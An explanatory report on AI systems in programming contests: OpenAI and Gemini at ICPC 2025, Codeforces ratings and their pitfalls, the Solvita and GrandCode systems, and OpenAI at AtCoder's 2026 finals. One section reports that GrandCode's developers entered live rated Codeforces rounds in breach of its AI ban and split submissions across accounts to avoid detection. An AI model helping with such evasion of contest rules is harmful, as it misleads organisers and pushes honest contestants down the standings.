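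Systems that score almost the same can differ widely in cost. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run cost $3.23 and Claude Fable 5's cost $17.20, although their scores differed by one point. Time is a poor way to compare systems with the students, because a computer can work on many lines of argument at once, and because the IMO gives no credit for finishing early, so a student's score doesn't show how long they took. A contest can show that a system is better than the best contestants only if it includes problems that they fail to solve in the time allowed.

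## The 2025 ICPC World Finals: more problems solved than any university team

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku on 4 September 2025, the best of the 139 university teams solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12. Google DeepMind's system solved 10, including one that no university team solved.

### Format and scoring

Ticong (2025) describes the contest format in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*. Three students share one workstation and have five hours to try to write a correct program for each problem. Judges run every submitted program on test cases that the team can't see, and a program that fails any of them earns nothing. According to a commenter in a Codeforces discussion started by the user jonathanirvings, the team learns the kind of failure, such as a wrong answer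 or a program that ran too long, but not which test caused it. The team may correct the program and submit again.

The team that solves the most problems wins, and penalty time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest until the judges accept a solution, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong submission. Wrong submissions on a problem the team never solves add no penalty time.

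The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows how the penalty added up for the champions, St. Petersburg State University. Their first program for Problem L, submitted in minute 19, was right and added 19 minutes. Their first program for Problem A was wrong and their second, in minute 255, was right, so A added 255 + 20 = 275 minutes. Over the 11 problems they solved, their acceptance times came to 1,278 minutes and they made 10 wrong submissions, for a total of 1,278 + 200 = 1,478.

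The winning university team solved its last problem, G, with two minutes left. Without it, the team would have tied the University of Tokyo at 10 problems, and Tokyo would have won on penalty time, with 1,116 minutes to the team's 1,140.

### Which problems the teams missed

The scoreboard also gives the totals for each problem, here from the most often solved to the least:

| Problem | Teams that solved it (of 139) | Minute of first correct solution | Submissions by all teams |
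|---|---|---|---|
| L | 138 | 6 | 193 |
| D | 138 | 14 | 170 |
| F | 135 | 17 | 273 |
| I | 135 | 23 | 211 |
| J | 128 | 35 | 287 |
| K | 72 | 69 | 154 |
| H | 66 | 71 | 278 |
| A | 45 | 73 | 130 |
| E | 20 | 113 | 74 |
| B | 8 | 53 | 72 |
| G | 2 | 270 | 31 |
| C | 0 | none | 4 |

The number of problems solved is a coarse measure near the top of the standings. In *Comments on World Finals Baku's Problemset*, the competitive programmer chenjb (2025) complained that the fourth-place team won gold and the seventeenth-place team won no medal, though both had solved the same number of problems. All 14 teams from fourth to seventeenth solved nine problems, 12 of them the same nine, and were ranked only by penalty time.

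C was the only problem that no team solved, and only four of the 139 teams submitted a solution to it, once each. This shows that these teams could not solve C in five hours alongside 11 other problems, but it is weaker evidence of how they would have done with an afternoon to spend on C alone.

### OpenAI's system

OpenAI entered an ensemble of models. OpenAI researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company had not trained any of them specifically for the ICPC (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an unreleased experimental reasoning model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit.

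GPT-5 solved 11 problems, each on the first submission. The experimental model solved the remaining problem, which took nine submissions. The system made 20 submissions in all, compared with the champions' 21. Because it solved more problems than anyone else, its penalty time could not affect its rank.

Ahmed El-Kishky, another OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, said the models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access. Rohaninejad said there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", which presumably means that OpenAI built no special software for the contest. Even so, one model picked from programs that two models had written, and this kind of selection is a harness's main function. Rohaninejad does not say how many programs the models wrote for each one they submitted.

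The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system got the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students. An official ICPC judge checked its submissions in parallel with theirs. OpenAI was supervised more closely here than at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, where it chose its own graders.

Accounts of the hardware differ. Ticong writes that the models worked with the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the students. But a commenter in the Codeforces discussion quotes the organisers' statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and used a special test environment for AI. The models could hardly have run on a student workstation, but both accounts could be accurate if the shared hardware was the machine that ran the finished programs.

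OpenAI does not plan to release the experimental model, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, so outsiders can't repeat the full experiment. GPT-5's share is easier to examine. Some contestants in the Codeforces discussion doubted that the public version could do as well, and one complained that it had failed on a recent Codeforces problem after more than 40 minutes.

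### Gemini's system

DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Lin and Cheng (2025) explain in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran their code and tests in a terminal, and then improved their programs based on all the attempts. DeepMind had trained the model with reinforcement learning on some of the hardest available programming problems, using feedback on its results.

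Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. Lin and Cheng say that it followed ICPC rules in an "online environment", but do not say whether it could search the internet. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted solutions were complete and correct but did not check the system that produced them, so this confirmation has much the same limits as the one at the mathematical olympiad.

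Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes and two more within three hours. If the 45 minutes are counted from its start, which was 10 minutes late, they ended 55 minutes into the contest, when all 139 teams together had solved six different problems. Much of Gemini's speed may come from running many attempts in parallel, which a team of three sharing one computer cannot do.

Lin and Cheng give Gemini's total time as 677 minutes and say that Gemini would have come second. That ranking holds even if the 677 minutes exclude both the penalties for wrong submissions and the late start. According to the Codeforces discussion, Gemini made 17 submissions for the 10 problems it solved, so at most seven wrong ones could count. Adding 140 minutes for those and 100 for the late start gives 917, still well below Tokyo's 1,116.

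The champions missed only Problem C, so they solved both of the problems that Gemini missed. DeepMind says that, based on internal tests, a similar version of Gemini would also have earned gold at the 2023 and 2024 finals, performing at the level of the world's top 20 competitive programmers. These tests are weaker evidence than the live contest because the model may have seen the older problems in training.

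### Problem C

In Problem C, a liquid flows through a network of ducts into a set of reservoirs. The task is to set the ducts so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings and a program can't try them all. Gemini solved the problem within half an hour.

Lin and Cheng outline the method briefly, and an invented example helps explain why it works. Liquid reaches a junction at 12 litres a minute and can flow through one duct to reservoir A, which holds 100 litres, or through another to reservoir B, which holds 200. A fills at 12% a minute if it receives all the liquid, and B at 6% if it does. The job ends only when both reservoirs are full, so the aim is to maximise the lower of the two filling rates.

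The answer is easy to find in this small network. If 4 litres a minute go to A and 8 to B, both fill at 4% a minute and are full after 25 minutes. No setting is faster, because 300 litres take 25 minutes to arrive at 12 litres a minute. This shortcut doesn't work for a large network, where one duct may feed several reservoirs.

Gemini's first step was to give each reservoir a priority. Let A have priority p, between 0 and 1, and let B have priority 1 − p. Any setting of the ducts then gets a score:

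score = p × (A's filling rate) + (1 − p) × (B's filling rate).

For fixed priorities, the best setting is much easier to find, because every litre should go wherever it adds most to the score. Here, everything should go to A, for a score of 12p, or to B, for a score of 6(1 − p), whichever is higher. In a larger network, a program can start at the reservoirs and work back, recording at each junction the most that a litre could add from there onwards. This is dynamic programming, which stores the answers to smaller problems and builds on them. The program can ignore partly open ducts, because splitting the liquid never scores higher than sending it all along the best route.

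The second step connects these scores to the original question. The score is a weighted average of the two filling rates, so it can never be less than the lower rate. For any p, the best score is therefore an upper limit on how fast the slower reservoir can fill. Different priorities give different limits:

| p | Everything to A | Everything to B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
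| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The lowest limit is 4, which is the correct answer. This is no coincidence. By the minimax theorem, a classic result in the theory of games, the lowest limit always equals the best rate that the slower reservoir can achieve:

highest possible value of the lower rate = lowest value, over all p, of the best score.

The theorem applies because ducts can be partly open, so any blend of two possible flows is also possible. A program can now search for the priorities that make the best score as low as possible, instead of searching through the settings of every duct.

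The last step is that search. In the example, the best score falls from 6 to 4 and then climbs to 12 as p goes from 0 to 1. A bowl-shaped curve like this has a single lowest level, which a ternary search can find quickly. The program computes the score one third and two thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third beside the higher score, and repeats the process on the rest. Here the scores at those points are 4 and 8, so the program first discards everything above 2/3. After 20 rounds, the remaining range is about 0.03% of its original length.

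With three reservoirs, two priorities can vary independently. The program runs a complete search for the second priority at each step of its search for the first, which is why Lin and Cheng call the searches nested. Each additional reservoir multiplies the work, so the method is practical only for a few reservoirs.

The techniques in this solution were all well known, and the hard part was seeing that a problem about plumbing could be turned into one about priorities. No team solved the problem that day, but Gemini was not the first to solve it, because the judges must already have had a correct solution to mark the programs against.

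### Twelve problems against eleven

Some press reports have confused C, the only problem that no human team solved, with the problem on which OpenAI's system needed nine submissions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, for example, describes the nine-submission problem as one that no human team solved.

Comments in the Codeforces discussion suggest that a different problem took nine submissions. One contestant found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had solved C before L, which nearly every team solved. Another replied that the system could have worked on all the problems in parallel, which would also explain why its submissions came so close together. A third wondered whether the public GPT-5 could really solve C, "as OpenAI claims". If GPT-5 did solve C, then C was not the nine-submission problem, which GPT-5 failed to solve.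 In that case, at least one human team also solved the problem that was hardest for OpenAI's system, because the champions solved every problem except C. It was probably G, which only two teams solved. The National University of Singapore solved it on its first submission.

OpenAI's system solved every problem that the best team of three university students solved, and problem C as well. No team matched its perfect score, whereas a perfect score of 42 at the mathematical olympiad would tie with the top human contestants. Gemini did not beat the best team, but it beat the other 138.

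No World Finals have been held since, so no AI system has yet had a chance to repeat the result. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* announced the next finals for 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

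## Codeforces: ratings and live rounds

Codeforces runs short online contests, called rounds, all year for anyone with an account, whereas the ICPC World Finals take place once a year for university teams that have qualified. Each Codeforces contestant has a rating that changes after every rated round. Developers often quote Codeforces ratings for their models because a rating puts a model on the same scale as human contestants. Most of these ratings come from rounds that had already ended. The site bans AI systems from live rated rounds, so the best-known live entry by a model was made in secret.

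### What a rating predicts

Codeforces adapts the Elo system from chess. The chance that one contestant finishes ahead of another is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_other − R_self)/400)).

A contestant's chance of beating an opponent depends only on the difference between their ratings. Contestants with equal ratings each have an even chance, and someone rated 400 points below an opponent has one chance in 11.

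In February 2026, Google announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. On 23 April, Codeforces listed Benq, its highest-rated person, at 3792. With a gap of 337 points, the model's chance of finishing ahead of Benq is 1/(1 + 10^(337/400)), or about 13%. This assumes that a rating of 3455 means the same for a model as for a person.

### Rating a model that never competed

To rate a model without entering it in a contest, researchers can give it the problems from a past round and work out where it would have placed. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, set out the calculation. If the people in the round have ratings r₁ to rₙ and the model's results would have put it in place m, its rating for the round is the number r that satisfies

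m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)).

Each term is the chance that one person finishes ahead of a contestant rated r, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish ahead. The sum falls as r rises, so a program can find the right r by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

Suppose 100 people all rated 1500 enter a round and a model's results would place it tenth. The model's rating r then satisfies 100/(1 + 10^((r − 1500)/400)) = 10, so r is about 1882. First place would give about 2298, and the model could not get more than that however easily it won. A stronger field would raise this ceiling.

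*CodeElo* (2025) popularized this method. It submitted each model's programs to the real Codeforces judge, where they had to pass the site's hidden tests. It allowed up to eight attempts at each problem, did not penalize time, and left out rounds from Division 1, which is for the highest-rated people. Most of the 33 models tested ranked in the lowest 20% of human participants.

Ignoring time favours a model, because an early solution in a live round earns more than a late one. Testing on past rounds also risks contamination, since Codeforces publishes their problems and solutions. People earn their ratings over many rounds that they cannot repeat, whereas a developer can choose which rounds to use and how often to run the model on them.

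Zheng and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They ran five models on their own copies of recent rounds, with up to nine attempts per problem. Submitting the correct program first, instead of after all the failed ones, raised one model's rating in one round by 394 points. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 rounds but only 948 in Division 4, which is for beginners. Another model's average varied by 349 points when the researchers repeated the same eight rounds three times. In one Division 1 round, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

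These figures come from two rounds per division. Averaging over more rounds would reduce the random variation, but it would not remove the effect of choosing the division or the order of submissions. Zheng and colleagues also note that DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model, while a later report listed the same version at 1530. A difference of 100 points between models tested by different companies therefore means very little.

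### From 808 to 3455

The overall rise is too large for such choices to explain. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaCode reached about 1300 in 2022, slightly below the middle of the field. OpenAI's 2025 paper on competitive programming gives the company's own figures of 808 for GPT-4o, 1673 for the reasoning model o1 and 2724 for its successor o3. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is not a reasoning model.

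The first known live result dates from September 2024. A comment under a post by the Codeforces user abbcdbbc describes an AI model that entered a rated round and performed at about 2200.

Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating of 3455 followed on 12 February 2026. The user dhuamanilu (2026) notes that Google listed the result as "No tools", meaning the model could not run its programs before submitting them. Li, Sun and colleagues equate the rating with eighth place among people, and point out that Google tested the model on past problems. In the April list, 3455 falls just below ksun48, who was eighth with 3461. By the rating formula, o3 would finish ahead of Benq in about one round in 470, and Gemini 3 Deep Think would do so in about one in eight.

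### The hardest problems

A rating combines easy and hard problems in one number, so it does not show where a model fails. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a 2025 benchmark designed to show this, draws on problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Olympiad medallists labelled the problems by the skills they require and went through models' failed programs line by line.

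The best early-2025 model solved 53% of the medium problems on its first attempt, without tools. No model solved any of the hard problems, which have difficulty ratings above 3000. Models did well on problems that needed a known technique and a lot of careful code. They did much worse when the solution depended on an observation specific to that problem or on splitting it into many cases, and they often gave confident explanations for wrong programs. The medallists found that human failures more often came from coding mistakes.

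The benchmark also gives each model a statistically fitted rating on the Codeforces scale, treating it as a virtual contestant, according to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page. Roughly speaking, this is the rating that best explains which problems the model solved. Google reported 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later.

Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. Under the rating formula, a contestant rated 2439 would solve a 3000-rated problem about 4% of the time, and one rated 2887 about 34% of the time. Li, Sun and colleagues found a rate similar to the second on their own benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, used by itself, solved seven of the 20 problems in the hardest category.

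### The same models with a harness

In *Solvita*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how much a harness could raise the ratings of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all released in 2026. On their own, the models levelled off at ratings between 2700 and 2850, but all three passed 3000 with the Solvita harness. By the rating formula, a contestant rated 3000 finishes ahead of one rated 2775 about 78% of the time.

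Solvita divides the work among four roles, all played by the same model. The Planner restates the problem in mathematical terms and picks a strategy. The Solver writes a program and fixes bugs with small edits instead of starting over. The Oracle builds tests, and the Hacker looks for inputs that break the program. Each role also has notes from earlier problems.

The harness learns which notes to use without changing the model. During training, the Solver attempts each problem once with its notes and once without them, and the software adjusts the weights of the notes that contributed based on the difference in the share of tests passed. If a program passes 90% of the tests with the notes and 60% without them, those notes gain weight, and if the program does worse with them, they lose weight.

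Most of the improvement came without any of this learning. On CodeContests, a benchmark of 165 past problems, GPT-5.4 solved 40.0% in a single pass, 67.7% with the four roles but no stored experience, and 82.4% with the trained notes. OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex CLI, solved 81.8% with the same model, one problem fewer. Testing and revising programs clearly helps, but having some harness that does this may matter more than Solvita's particular design.

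The ratings above 3000 are less certain than those benchmark results. They come from 12 rounds with 76 problems, numbered 952 to 963. Codeforces numbers its rounds roughly in order, and the rounds that Zheng and colleagues collected from February 2025 onwards have numbers in the thousands, so Solvita's rounds must be older. Models released in 2026 could therefore have been trained on the solutions, although the paper describes the rounds as recent and later than the models' training data. Contamination would probably raise the ratings both with and without the harness. It could also have widened the gap between them, because Solvita's notes drew on Codeforces problems and their published solutions.

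### How GrandCode works

GrandCode avoided the problem of old solutions by entering live rounds. Li, Sun and colleagues at DeepReinforce built it around a main solver based on Qwen 3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One smaller model proposes hypotheses about the problem, and another condenses long chains of reasoning, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. A fourth component writes tests.

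In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a problem depends on a list of numbers. The hypothesis model proposes that a key quantity equals the greatest distance between the first and last appearance of the same number. The software generates many short lists and computes the right answer for each by trying every possibility. If the formula fails on any list, the model receives the counterexample and revises its hypothesis. The main solver receives only hypotheses that have passed every check.

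The test writer compares candidate programs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is usually wrong, so the software keeps that input and generates more like it. Li, Sun and colleagues checked this on 50 Codeforces problems. 42 of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed the site's hidden tests, and with the improved tests this rose to 48. The last two succeeded only after the system used feedback from the Codeforces judge.

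The developers trained the main solver in several stages and measured it on 100 problems, 20 of them in the hardest category:

| Stage | Problems solved (of 100) | Hardest problems solved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen 3.5 | 64 | 4 |
| Further training on generated problems and working | 71 | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73 | 7 |
| Summaries of long working added | 72 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81 | 13 |
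| Reinforcement learning on the problem being solved | 85 | 15 |

The first two training stages were largely distillation, because Qwen imitated step-by-step working written by Claude, Gemini and other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the problems, including seven of the hardest. Distillation brought Qwen's performance close to that of those models but not above it, and reinforcement learning then nearly doubled its score on the hardest problems. The reinforcement learning stage also trained the solver and its assistants to work together, so the gain is not due to a better solver alone.

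A program earned no reward if it failed to run or gave a wrong answer on the tests. A correct program's reward depended on how much faster it ran than a brute-force solution. Training used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Ordinary GRPO waits for the final reward, which can take a long time to arrive when each program needs several rounds of testing. GrandCode updates the model as soon as an early step has a score and corrects the update later. For example, if a hypothesis scores 0.6 when checked and the finished program scores 1, the training software first uses 0.6 and later adds the remaining 0.4 as a correction. It scales each part separately before using it.

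GrandCode keeps learning during a contest. For easy problems, it generates many programs in parallel and tests them. If none works, it starts reinforcement learning on that problem, adjusting a small set of extra parameters. Ordinary training is meant to improve the average attempt, but a contestant needs only one correct program, so GrandCode gradually gives more weight to the best attempts. It ranks N attempts from best to worst and gives the attempt in place j a weight proportional to e^(−λj). When λ is 0, all attempts count equally. With three attempts and λ = 1, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

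### Three first places

Li, Sun and colleagues report that GrandCode came first in three rounds in March 2026 and was the first entrant to solve every problem in each:

| Round | Division | Score if submitted at once | Score from one account | Minutes to solve everything | Length in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 2 | 9,269 | 8,334 | 51 | 120 |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 | 16,511 | 15,008 | 101 | 150 |
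| 1089 | 2 | 11,596 | 9,506 | 57 | 135 |

There are two scores because the developers were trying to avoid detection. They submitted each solution separately as soon as it was ready, and later submitted the full set from a single account when the human contestants had nearly finished. According to the paper, Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and watches high-ranking accounts most closely.

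This arrangement kept some wrong submissions from counting against the single account. Li, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this but say the effect is small, because GrandCode never needed more than four attempts at a problem. Codeforces normally deducts 50 points for each wrong attempt at a problem that the contestant later solves. Round 1088 had nine scored tasks, counting two versions of problem C, so with at most three wrong attempts on each, the penalty would have been no more than 1,350 points. Subtracting that from 16,511 leaves 15,161, still above the 15,008 that the paper reports as the winning score. The same calculation gives 8,369 for Round 1087 and 10,546 for Round 1089, both also higher than the single account's scores. If the reported standings are right, the missing penalties did not decide any of the three results.

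The choice of rounds is a more serious problem for the claim that GrandCode beats all human contestants. Two of the three were for Division 2, so the strongest people had little reason to enter, though some strong contestants took part unofficially. OtterZ (2026), in *Codeforces Round 1087 (Div. 2) Announcement*, lists the top ten overall and the top ten whose ratings the round could change. Four people on the first list are missing from the second. But none of the ten highest-rated Codeforces users a month later appears on either list.

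Round 1088 was a much better test, because it was rated for both divisions and offered prizes to the top 15. The organiser Proof_by_QED (2026) lists turmax, tourist and ksun48 as the top three and Kevin114514 as 14th. All four were among the ten highest-rated people in April. The other six, including Benq and the second-ranked VivaciousAubergine, are not in the top 15. They may have placed lower or not competed.

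The claim that GrandCode beat the very best therefore depends mainly on one round. If it had been as strong as those four people, it would have had a one-in-five chance of finishing ahead of all of them. Solving every problem first, with almost 50 minutes to spare, is better evidence than the placing alone. However, GrandCode could work on many programs in parallel, as Gemini could at the ICPC.

The published lists for Rounds 1087 and 1088 do not include GrandCode's accounts. Codeforces may have removed them before the organisers drew up the lists, as it does with suspected cheats. The entries broke a rule that the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, announced in 2024. It forbids contestants from giving a problem to an AI system and receiving a solution, and covers unofficial participants in rated rounds as well as registered ones. Nobody at Codeforces knew to supervise the entries, so the evidence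 that GrandCode worked without human help comes from its developers.

### Other AI use in rated rounds

People other than GrandCode's developers also entered AI solutions in rated rounds. DNR, a Codeforces user, reported that AI had solved at least seven of the eight problems in one top-division round. DNR estimated that a cheat who quickly gave the problems to GPT would have finished fourth or better, and wrote that AI users had beaten the contestant tourist in the two most recent top-division rounds. These are one user's observations, made before the site had finished removing cheats.

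If they are right, the human scale used to measure models is changing too. Undetected AI users push honest contestants down the standings and lower their ratings. One person who replied to DNR guessed that more than a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 rounds were cheats, even after removals. A model rated against those standings is partly being compared with other models. A contest with invited finalists and a declared AI entrant avoids this problem. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system beat every finalist at one such contest, the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals.

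## The AtCoder World Tour Finals of 2025 and 2026

AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, brings leading competitive programmers to Tokyo each year for its World Tour Finals. The event has an algorithm division and a heuristic division, with 12 finalists in each. OpenAI sponsored it in both 2025 and 2026 and entered a system in exhibition matches against the finalists. OpenAI came second in the heuristic division in 2025, the only one it entered that year, and won both divisions in 2026.

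### How people qualify

AtCoder chose the 2026 finalists by their results in its open contests during 2025. First place in a contest earned 100 points, second place 75 and third place 60, down to 1 point for 30th. In the heuristic division, short contests counted half as much as long ones. AtCoder invited the 12 people with the most points in each division, and if someone could not come to Tokyo, the next person in the ranking took their place.

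Unlike the mathematical olympiad and the ICPC World Finals, the event is open to non-students and has no country quotas. Some finalists have taken part in student contests. The algorithm finalist tour1st has competed at an ICPC World Finals, and the heuristic finalist yokozuna57 has a gold medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics.

The finalists were not exactly the 12 strongest competitors in the world. According to the profiles in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English*, the last person to qualify for the algorithm division had 89 points, less than one win was worth, so a single good day could decide who went to Tokyo. Two higher-ranked people did not take part. Benq, the highest-rated person on Codeforces that April, was also absent. But the finalists included tourist, ksun48 and turmax, who were all in the Codeforces top ten at the time.

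### Exact answers and better answers

A problem in the algorithm division has an exact solution, and a program must find it within a time limit on every hidden test. *THIRD Programming Contest 2026(AtCoder Heuristic Contest 061) Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2026) explains that in a heuristic contest the best possible answer is hard to find, and contestants try to produce a better answer than their rivals.

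For example, finding a delivery van's shortest route between two towns is an algorithm problem, because known methods always find it quickly. Finding the van's shortest round trip through several hundred towns is a heuristic problem, because no known method quickly finds the best trip on every map. A contest on the round-trip problem would score each program by how short its trips were.

Programs for such problems often start with any answer and improve it by small changes. Suppose towns A, B, C and D are at the corners, in that order, of a rectangle 4 km long and 3 km wide. A van that takes the route A, C, B, D, A drives along both diagonals and covers 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16 km. Swapping B and C shortens the route to 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 14 km, so the program keeps the swap and tries another.

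With more towns, a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a mediocre trip that no single swap makes shorter. A common remedy, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a change for the worse. If a swap adds d kilometres, the program accepts it with probability

e^(−d/T),

where T is a number that the program gradually lowers. A swap that adds 2 km has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 2, but only a 2% chance when T is 0.5. The program explores freely at first and becomes more selective later.

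Contestants try to make the program better at improving its answer, for example by making it run faster or giving it better changes to try. They can score each new version on their own inputs and submit it to AtCoder as often as every five minutes without a penalty. AtCoder shows a provisional ranking during the contest, then decides the final ranking by running each contestant's last working submission on new inputs, so fitting a program closely to the provisional inputs does not help.

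### Second place in 2025

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours and had one task, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists as "Group Commands and Wall Planning". Each contestant's program had to send robots on a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. The program could first add walls and assign robots to groups, then move the robots individually or by group.

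If robot A has to move three squares right and robot B one, moving them separately takes four commands. Moving them as a group takes three if an added wall stops B after its first step. In the drawing, small letters mark the destinations and the vertical bar is the wall.

```
Start               After three group commands

A  .   .  a         .  .   .  A
B  b | .  .         .  B | .  .
```

With many robots, the groups, routes and walls all affect one another, and robots can block each other. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, thought ten hours was too short to write a program that planned all of this together. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, by the Korean journalist 홍 (2026), reports that he instead put the robots in one group, sent the group along a fixed route, and improved the result by changing the walls. Robots that had not reached their destinations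 by the end moved there individually. He prefers simple methods because he can test and revise them quickly and loses less time if the idea is wrong.

OpenAI's model competed without human help and under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the contest, losing the lead for a while and then regaining it, until Psyho overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of about 9.5%.

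Psyho was the only person to beat the model, which had already finished ahead of the other 11 finalists. He had earlier helped develop OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 against human players. In his analysis of the final, he listed the ability to try many changes at once as one of AI's strengths and warned against drawing firm conclusions from one contest. That warning applies to both his win and the model's second place, because a contest with only one task may happen to suit one contestant's approach.

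### An agent wins an open contest

Other evidence came from AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, which anyone can enter. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reports that the company's ALE-Agent system placed 21st in a field of about 1,000 people in May 2025. After the 2025 final, ALE-Agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour event with 804 human participants. The agent used models from the leading developers and a large amount of test-time compute.

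Sakana AI says that during the contest the agent found a new algorithm that did better than the one the problem setters had in mind. This is possible in a heuristic contest because the setters do not know the best answer. The field was weaker than at a World Tour Final, where every contestant has qualified through a year of similar results, but the win shows that OpenAI's model was not the only one close to the top.

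### The 2026 heuristic final

In July 2026 the finalists in the heuristic contest had two days for a single problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to help people succeed. The extra time might also have seemed likely to help, since Psyho had needed almost all of the ten-hour contest in 2025 to overtake the model.

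OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho, the only person who had beaten its predecessor, wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors". He was not one of the 12 finalists in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English*, but terry_u16, the human runner-up in 2025, was. Psyho's absence probably did not decide the result, given the wide margin he described.

The size of the lead is hard to express in points. Psyho told Understanding AI that he guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was difficult to predict. If "a few" means three, the finalists would have needed at least five days instead of two. By this estimate, the best contestants could not have matched the system in the time allowed, but strong programmers could have done so in a week. The estimate does not account for what the system could have done with the same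 extra days.

Even within the two days, the working time may have been unequal. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the site took no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second, so the finalists could sleep without falling behind in submissions. If OpenAI's system kept working through the night, it had up to ten more hours of working time than anyone who slept.

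### The 2026 algorithm final, hour by hour

The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours, with five problems set by maroonrk. Contestants got all of a problem's points or none, and each wrong submission added only five minutes to a time penalty used to break ties. In the finalist profiles that AtCoder published, ksun48, who had qualified second, gave "Lose gracefully to LLMs" as an aim for the event.

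According to The Decoder, the system solved problems A, B and C at about the same pace as in OpenAI's earlier tests, in which it had usually finished a whole contest in under an hour. Two hours into the final, it had made several attempts at D and E, and all had failed. The finalists were also struggling, and none had yet solved more than one problem.

The system solved D after about three hours and finished with E some time later, earning all 8,300 points. The best human score was 4,300, by tour1st, a Chinese programmer whose name resembles that of tourist, the top qualifier. No finalist solved C or E, so according to the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, tour1st must have solved A, B and D.

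| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Best human scorer, tour1st |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved early | solved |
| B | 900 | solved early | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved early | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved last | not solved |

The system scored almost twice as many points as tour1st, but this makes the gap look larger than it was because the total depends on how the organisers weighted each problem. The system led by two problems. If tour1st had also solved C, the scores would have been 8,300 and 5,800.

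Problem C was one of three problems the system solved quickly, but none of the 12 finalists solved it. At least one finalist solved D, which held the system up for hours. Contest strategy may partly explain this difference. D was worth 1,000 points more than C, so a finalist with time for only one of them had a good reason to choose D. Some finalists might have solved C with more time, as might some teams with the ICPC problem that no team solved.

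Psyho, who followed the match on X, thought the slow progress on D and E was significant because earlier systems either found a solution quickly or failed, while this one kept working on a problem for hours until it solved it. He also said the problems at AtCoder's on-site algorithm finals require a lot of thought and relatively little code. The speed at which a computer can write code therefore explains little of the system's lead, though its ability to pursue many ideas in parallel could explain much more.

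### What OpenAI disclosed about the system

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system during the livestream of the algorithm final. It consisted of a model and a small harness that let the model use more test-time compute. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, and the system had no internet access. Minaiev had expected it to solve all five problems, but said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. He also said that six months earlier, OpenAI could not have solved most of the five.

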